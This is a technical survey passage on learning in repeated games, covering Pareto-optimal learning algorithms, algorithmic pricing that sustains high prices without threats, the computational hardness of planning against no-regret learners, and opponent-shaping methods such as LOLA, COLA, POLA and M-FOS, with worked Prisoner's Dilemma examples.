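A learner who knows the opponent's payoffs can look for the best algorithm to commit to. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) considers a learner who knows only their own payoffs. The opponent sees the algorithm and chooses the best plan against it. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every possible opponent and clearly more against some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

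A learning algorithm can be represented by its menu, the set of long-run distributions over pairs of actions that an opponent can bring about. Suppose Bob uses a learning algorithm against Ann in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If his algorithm has vanishing external regret, its menu contains only distributions in which he always defects. If he plays tit-for-tat, the menu consists of all distributions in which Ann defects alone as often as Bob does, because Ann has to return to cooperation as often as she leaves it.

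Neither algorithm dominates the other, because Bob's better choice depends on what his opponent values. An opponent with the usual payoffs would choose mutual defection from the no-regret algorithm's menu and mutual cooperation from tit-for-tat's, so Bob would earn 0.2 with the no-regret algorithm and 0.6 with tit-for-tat. But an opponent who simply likes cooperating would cooperate in both cases, so Bob would earn 1.0 with the no-regret algorithm and 0.6 with tit-for-tat.

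Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every algorithm with vanishing swap regret is Pareto-optimal. All such algorithms have the same menu, so an opponent has no reason to treat them differently. Multiplicative weights and its relatives are dominated in large classes of games. A menu with flat faces is Pareto-optimal exactly when its worst outcomes for the learner are the same as those on the swap-regret menu. Multiplicative weights fails this condition in the three-action game, where Ann's two-phase plan holds Bob to 0, the least any opponent can hold him to, through an outcome that a swap-regret learner would not allow.

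But minimising swap regret is not always the best choice. There are infinitely many Pareto-optimal algorithms, and in many cases the one that dominates multiplicative weights is not a swap-regret algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also cite work on contracts in which both sides gain when the learner can be manipulated. They suggest starting from the swap-regret menu and adding outcomes that the learner would like the opponent to choose.

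### High prices without threats

In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that an equilibrium over algorithms can have high prices without punishment. In its model, two sellers choose prices between 0 and 1. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, and the sellers split it if their prices are equal. On a fine price grid, the one-shot equilibrium price is close to 0.

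Suppose Bob uses a no-regret algorithm and Ann draws a price uniformly at random in every round. If Bob charges p, he wins the market with probability 1 − p, so he learns to charge about 0.5 and earns 0.25 a round. Ann sells whenever her price is below his, which earns her about 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price, even though Ann never reacts to Bob's prices.

She can do better with another fixed distribution. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best one for grids of up to 200 prices and found an average price of about 2/e, or 0.74. On a very fine grid, we can derive this figure directly. Ann chooses her prices so that the chance of charging more than p is 1/(ep) for every p between 1/e and 1. Every price in that range earns Bob 1/e, about 0.37, and a tiny adjustment to Ann's distribution makes the highest one his best choice. Ann undercuts him about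 63% of the time and also earns 1/e.

If Bob's algorithm has vanishing swap regret, this pair is an approximate equilibrium of the game over algorithms, because Ann cannot earn more than her Stackelberg value and Bob is already playing a best reply to a fixed distribution. Ann still has an external regret of about 0.63 a round, since always undercutting Bob's high price would earn her nearly 1 a round if he never reacted. She holds back because he would learn to lower his price, which would be ordinary competition and not a programmed punishment.

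Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that prices become competitive if both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms or if both have vanishing swap regret. But two such sellers are not in equilibrium in their choice of algorithm, because either could raise their payoff from almost nothing to about 0.37 by switching to the fixed distribution. Competitive prices in this model therefore depend on both sellers continuing to learn despite this incentive to switch.

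This equilibrium produces high prices without threats or a failure to optimise, the two causes economists often give for them. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to change. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that collusion requires every party to be complicit, whereas here only the seller with the fixed distribution behaves non-competitively. The other seller does what any good pricing algorithm would do when demand is stable. Hartline accepts the mathematics, so the dispute is over what to call the outcome. He adds that regulators who want competitive prices would have to restrict both sellers who manipulate a learner and sellers who merely price without optimising, and may struggle to tell them apart.

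### How hard it is to plan against a learner

A planner facing a swap-regret learner only needs to compute the Stackelberg strategy, which takes a few small linear programs. Planning against a mean-based learner is much harder, because each action changes the payoff totals that determine the learner's later behaviour. Deng and colleagues described the best plan as the solution to a control problem in which the planner steers those totals over time, but left open how to solve it.

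Several results show that finding a nearly optimal plan is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) gave the first such result, for fictitious play, but it covered only plans whose total payoff is within a constant of the best. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, extended the result to multiplicative weights and to plans whose shortfall from the best grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They built games in which a nearly optimal plan would also solve the travelling salesman problem with distances of 1 and 2.

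*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves the same for every deterministic mean-based learner whose probabilities follow the totals closely enough, even if the planner may randomise. In the games it uses, each of the planner's choices stands for a point in a network. The planner has to activate a point before collecting a reward from it, and some of the learner's actions serve as alarms when the planner activates two linked points. Anyone who could compute a nearly optimal plan could therefore find a large set of points with no links between them, and finding such a set is another hard problem.

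Planning is easier in zero-sum games. If the planner plays a best reply to the learner's current probabilities in each round, its total payoff is within the learner's regret of what the best possible plan would earn. But planning can be hard in games that are only slightly more general. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) considers games in which adding the two players' payoff matrices gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one row. Fast methods can find a Nash equilibrium in these games, but planning nearly optimally against the replicator dynamic is hard, even if the planner has to use the same mixture throughout.

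These theorems rule out a fast method that finds a nearly optimal plan in every game, but an opponent can still exploit a learner in particular games. Ann's simple two-phase plan, for example, earns 0.9 a round where the best commitment earns 0. Assos and colleagues also cite a fast method for planning against multiplicative weights when each player has only two actions.

Ann's plans also assume that she knows Bob's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies planners who may have to learn how to lead, and measures their loss as the gap between the Stackelberg value and what they earn. Brown and colleagues show that learning to lead can take exponentially longer against a mean-based learner than against a swap-regret learner. In their games, the planner sees a mean-based learner's best reply to an action only after that action dominates the history of play, so each new test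 has to be several times longer than all the earlier ones together. Gradient methods that influence the opponent look only a step or so ahead instead of planning the whole game.

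## Learners that take the other player's learning into account

A player who knows the other's learning rule can plan against it, as Ann did with her two-phase plan. If both players are learning, each can try to influence how the other learns. Machine-learning researchers call this opponent shaping. They usually compare it with naive learning, in which each player treats the other's current strategy as fixed.

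### Why independent gradient learners defect

Suppose Ann and Bob each use a memory-one strategy, given by five probabilities of cooperating. After each game, a naive learner shifts its probabilities slightly in the direction that raises its own payoff against the other player's current strategy.

To see where this leads, suppose the players react only to each other's last move and care about long-run averages. Let p and q be the shares of rounds in which Ann and Bob cooperate. Let r be Bob's reciprocity, the probability that he cooperates after she cooperates minus the probability that he does so after she defects. With payoffs of 0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 0, cooperating slightly more often costs Ann 0.2(1 + q) per unit of extra cooperation, and Bob's reaction returns r(0.8 − 0.2p). She therefore gains only if

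r > (1 + q) / (4 − p).

If both cooperate half the time, r has to exceed 0.43 for Ann to learn to cooperate more. When we draw Bob's two probabilities at random between 0 and 1, r exceeds 0.43 in about one case in six. In the other cases, Ann learns to defect more.

Naive learning isn't directed toward reciprocity either. Against such a Bob, Ann's payoff depends on her strategy only through how often she cooperates overall. If cooperating less raises her payoff, the update lowers both her probability of cooperating after he cooperates and her probability of cooperating after he defects. To learn tit-for-tat, she would have to raise the first and lower the second.

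### Differentiating through the other player's next step

LOLA, the method introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), modifies the update so that Ann gets credit for changes to her policy that make Bob's next learning step better for her.

Write θ_A and θ_B for the two players' strategy parameters and V_A and V_B for their expected payoffs. A naive Ann moves in the direction ∇_A V_A, where ∇_A is the gradient with respect to her own parameters. A LOLA player expects Bob to take a naive step

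Δθ_B = η ∇_B V_B(θ_A, θ_B)

and tries to raise V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B), her payoff after that step. The number η, often called the look-ahead rate, is the step size she assumes for Bob. For a small step, her payoff is approximately V_A + Δθ_B · ∇_B V_A. Bob's step depends on θ_A, so differentiating it gives an extra term:

∇_A V_A + η (∇_A ∇_B V_B) ∇_B V_A.

The extra term is the product of two factors. The first, ∇_B V_A, is how much a change in Bob's strategy affects Ann's payoff. The second, ∇_A ∇_B V_B, is how a change in Ann's strategy affects the direction in which Bob will learn.

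Suppose Bob cooperates with probability 0.5 whatever happens, and Ann cooperates with probability 0.5 after either of his moves. An increase in Bob's cooperation raises Ann's payoff by 0.7 per unit. Bob's gain from cooperating rises by 0.6 per unit if Ann becomes more likely to cooperate after he cooperates, and falls by 0.8 per unit if she becomes more likely to cooperate after he defects.

| Ann's probability of cooperating | Naive gradient | Extra term | Total when η = 1 |
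|---|---|---|---|
| After Bob cooperates | −0.15 | +0.42η | +0.27 |
| After Bob defects | −0.15 | −0.56η | −0.71 |

The extra term rewards Ann for cooperating after Bob cooperates and penalises her for cooperating after he defects, so it pushes her towards tit-for-tat. If η is below about 0.36, her probability of cooperating after he cooperates still falls. Once she cooperates with probability, say, 0.7 after he cooperates and 0.2 after he defects, a naive Bob gains by cooperating more.

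### The first experiments

Foerster and colleagues gave both players memory-one strategies and a discount factor of 0.96. Their payoffs were −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator. If we add 2 to each, which changes no one's incentives, mutual defection is worth 0, mutual cooperation 1, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator −1. On this scale, the results of 50 training runs were:

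| Both players use | Share playing tit-for-tat | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning, exact gradients | 20.8% | 0.02 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | 0.94 |
| Naive learning, gradients estimated from play | 20.0% | 0.02 |
| LOLA, gradients estimated from play | 66.4% | 0.83 |

The 20.8% for naive learners cannot mean that one pair in five cooperated, because their payoff was almost exactly that of mutual defection.

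"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also tests LOLA in the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA players picked up were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when the LOLA players had to infer each other's strategies from behaviour.

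Foerster and colleagues tested the stability of these results by changing one player's learning rule. Against a LOLA player, a player earned 0.96 with LOLA, 0.46 with naive learning, and 0.83 with second-order LOLA, which assumes that the other player uses ordinary LOLA. LOLA also had the highest average payoff in a tournament against several older learning algorithms. These tests do not directly show that the learned strategies are best replies to each other.

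We can check this by hand for strategies that react only to the other player's last move. With these payoffs, cooperating lowers Ann's payoff by 1 now and raises her expected payoff in the next round by 2r, so steady cooperation is a best reply if 0.96 × 2r is at least 1, or r is at least 0.52. Two exact tit-for-tat players easily meet this condition, and rough versions that cooperate almost all the time are close to a repeated-game equilibrium. They are not subgame-perfect at this discount factor.

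### Learners that push too hard

LOLA can also move players away from an equilibrium they have already reached. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) shows this with two people who face opposite directions on a tandem bicycle. They choose pedalling forces x and y, and their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Naive learners come to rest wherever x + y = 1, where their losses sum to zero. Each LOLA player pedals harder, expecting the other to ease off, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour. With a learning rate of 0.1, LOLA players end up at x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9 per player.

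It can do far more harm in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each loses 100 if they crash. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found that two LOLA players averaged a payoff of −85.96, because each drove straight on to make the other swerve.

LOLA's update also depends on how we write the strategies down. In the example above, suppose we describe Bob's cooperation by z = 2q instead of q. His strategy is the same, but a gradient step in z changes q by only a quarter as much. With η = 1, the extra term for cooperating after Bob cooperates drops from 0.42 to 0.105, so Ann's probability of doing so falls instead of rising.

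*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) showed that the way strategies are parameterized can change where two learners end up. When memory-one strategies were re-expressed in new coordinates that could still represent every strategy, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) no longer learned tit-for-tat. When neural networks represented the strategies, LOLA often converged to unconditional defection. Players who have to infer each other's strategies face the further problem that they can't observe which parameters the other uses.

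### Three repairs

Letcher and colleagues began with LookAhead, an older method that predicts Bob's next step but treats the prediction as fixed. LookAhead stays at equilibria but does no shaping, and its players mostly defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their method, stable opponent shaping, adds LOLA's shaping term to LookAhead with a weight between 0 and 1. The weight falls if the shaping term would push too strongly against LookAhead's direction, and shrinks towards zero as the players approach a point where both naive gradients are zero.

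Letcher and colleagues proved that the method converges to certain stable rest points if it starts close enough to one and the learning rate is small. These points need not be Nash equilibria, and the theorem does not show that the method favors cooperative ones. In 300 runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs using the method mostly learned tit-for-tat, with payoffs almost identical to LOLA's. In the tandem game, they reached an average loss of 0.

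Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, addressed LOLA's false assumption that the other player is naive. Two update rules are consistent if each is the right gradient step given the step the other will actually take. One approach is to raise the order of LOLA indefinitely, so that each player models a player who models a player, and so on. If this process converges, its limit is consistent under mild conditions, but it may not converge. For example, in the tandem game with a learning rate of 1 and x + y = 1, the successive orders prescribe steps of 0, 4, 12 and 28. COLA instead trains two neural networks to output updates that satisfy both consistency conditions.

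Researchers had suspected that LOLA's false assumption caused its arrogant behaviour. Willi and colleagues disproved this by showing that consistent rules can also fail to stay at any stable rest point of the tandem game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every method they tested learned to defect at a look-ahead rate of 0.03. At a rate of 1.0, two COLA players learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat and earned nearly the highest possible total payoff. This is weak evidence that consistency itself helps, since COLA was much further from satisfying the two conditions in this game than in the simpler ones.

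Zhao and colleagues designed POLA to remove LOLA's dependence on parameters. In POLA, Ann looks for a strategy that does well after Bob's response, with a penalty for changing her behaviour too much, whereas LOLA in effect penalises changes in her parameters. Two ways of parameterising the same strategy therefore lead to the same new behaviour under POLA, provided that each optimisation has a single solution. Exact POLA is usually too hard to compute, but approximate versions learned reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA, including with neural networks.

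### Learning as the environment of a longer game

All these methods look only a step or so ahead. Lu and colleagues instead treat the whole learning process as a meta-game, in which each move is the choice of a strategy for one complete repeated game. The player collects the payoff from that game, the opponent updates by its own rule, and the player chooses again. Their method, M-FOS, learns by trial and error which sequence of strategies earns the most. It does not require the opponent's payoffs or learning rule, although in the Prisoner's Dilemma it takes the opponent's current strategy as an input.

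Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs and discount factor as Foerster and colleagues, with 100 learning steps per run. The table gives the row player's payoff, again with 2 added:

| | Against M-FOS | Against naive learning | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 0.99 | 1.49 | 1.27 |
| Naive learning | −0.14 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| LOLA | −0.09 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperates, then switches back and forth between exploiting this cooperation and defecting. The naive learner updates in small steps, so it always lags behind these switches. It earns less than the 0 that constant defection would guarantee, so its external regret and policy regret are both at least 0.14 a round.

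The results in the last column change the conclusion from the earlier tests of LOLA. Two LOLA players are in equilibrium if they can choose only among naive learning, LOLA and second-order LOLA, but a player who can choose M-FOS gains by switching. This result depends on how M-FOS is trained. Lu and colleagues report the result from the better of two training methods for each pairing. A genetic algorithm produced the payoff of 1.27 against LOLA, while the standard reinforcement-learning method led to near-perfect cooperation, with payoffs of about 0.97 and 0.98.

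M-FOS also learned a version of extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. For example, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 0, Ann could cooperate 60% of the time after Bob cooperates and never after he defects. Bob's best reply is to cooperate in every round, which earns him 0.36, compared with 0.34 for alternating and 0.2 for always defecting. Ann earns 0.76. This is not an equilibrium, because if Bob always cooperates, Ann would earn more by always defecting.

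Two M-FOS players face the original problem again in the meta-game, where each is an independent learner. Lu and colleagues therefore first trained M-FOS against naive learners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS players. The final strategies were mostly close to tit-for-tat. Testing the meta-strategies directly would require freezing one of the final players and training a new one against it. The 0.99 in the table comes from players trained together, so it is not a result of that test.

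### Gradients that count the other player's updates

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game. Real learners update after a batch of games, so one move by Ann has only a small effect on Bob's update. But that update changes his play in every later game.

Suppose a batch contains 100 games of 100 rounds, and one act of cooperation makes Bob 0.001 more likely to cooperate in every round of the next batch. Ann loses at most 0.4 by cooperating. She gains at least 0.06 in each game of the next batch, which isn't enough in a single game but adds up to at least 6 over all 100. Meulemans and colleagues derived a policy gradient that counts the whole batch correctly and doesn't require differentiating through Bob's update. Ann uses one neural network that remembers several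 successive games, so she can see Bob learning.

The experiments tested the method against naive learners and in groups that also contained other learning-aware players, both in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a more complex game. The proposed explanation for cooperation is that playing against naive learners teaches a learning-aware player to extort, and when two extortionists meet, each gains by cooperating more, so they move towards cooperation. This explanation requires a population that contains both kinds of player.

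The second step also works in the reference Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate 60% of the time after cooperation and never after defection, they end up in mutual defection. But each player's reciprocity is 0.6, well above the 0.25 threshold at which extra cooperation becomes profitable in this game. The gradient is guaranteed to be correct only when the co-players' learning rules stay fixed, so the guarantee does not establish that two learning-aware players reach mutual best replies.

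*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) simplifies shaping further by assuming that Bob tends to choose actions with high long-term value for himself. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the player's average result in that situation. In place of Ann's ordinary advantage A_t, the method uses

A_t + βδ (Σ_{k<t} δ^(t−k) A_k) B_t,

where B_t is Bob's advantage, δ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. If Ann has done well recently, the sum is positive and she favours actions that help Bob. If she has done badly, she favours actions that hurt him.

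Suppose δ = 0.9 and β = 2, and cooperating now has an advantage of −0.1 for Ann and 0.4 for Bob. If Ann's advantage in the only previous round was 0.3, the adjusted figure is 0.09 and she learns to cooperate. If her advantage in that round was −0.3, the adjusted figure is −0.29 and she learns to defect.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learned memory-one strategy closely resembles tit-for-tat. The remaining difference matters for equilibrium because, in the reference game, alternating between defection and cooperation becomes profitable against a partner who forgives more than a third of defections.

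The simple formula has made shaping easier to use in larger settings. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends it to more than two players, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) instead adapts M-FOS to language-model agents.

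### Working out who the other player is during the game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that players don't need special shaping machinery. They trained small neural networks that remember an entire 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against opponents with random, fixed memory-one strategies, and had to work out from the other player's moves which kind of opponent it faced.

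One of their two training methods was a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the other, a network learned to predict the whole course of a game, including the player's own moves. It then estimated each action's value by simulating the next 15 rounds and made higher-value actions more likely.

Learners of both types ended up cooperating with each other, across 10 training runs each. When Weis and colleagues told the learners who they were facing, or removed the random opponents, the learners defected. To explain this, they repeated the process in stages:

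1. A network trained only against random fixed strategies learned to adapt to its opponent within a game.
2. They froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort it, at the frozen network's expense.
3. Two extortionists trained together moved towards cooperation.

The last stage was less reliable with the standard algorithm because some pairs later returned to defection. Extortion was not always very profitable. The predictive learner earned about 0.9 a round against the frozen network, less than the 1 it would have got from mutual cooperation, while the standard algorithm earned about 1.25.

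Training a new player against a frozen one is a useful test for best replies, but Weis and colleagues applied it to the network from the first stage, not to the final cooperating pairs. For the predictive method, they show theoretically that if training settles and each network predicts the resulting play perfectly, the pair is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to its own model of the other, and that model has to be accurate only for situations that arise in play.

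Kalai and Lehrer's theorem on Bayesian learners has the same gap. In their proof, Weis and colleagues fill in the missing beliefs by assuming that any action a player never takes leads to the worst possible payoff from then on. A pair that satisfies their theorem can therefore have large policy regret and be far from a repeated-game equilibrium.

The games have a fixed last round, so steady cooperation cannot be an exact equilibrium, but defecting at the end would raise a player's average payoff by only 0.01 per round. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for networks of this size to behave as they would in an endless game.
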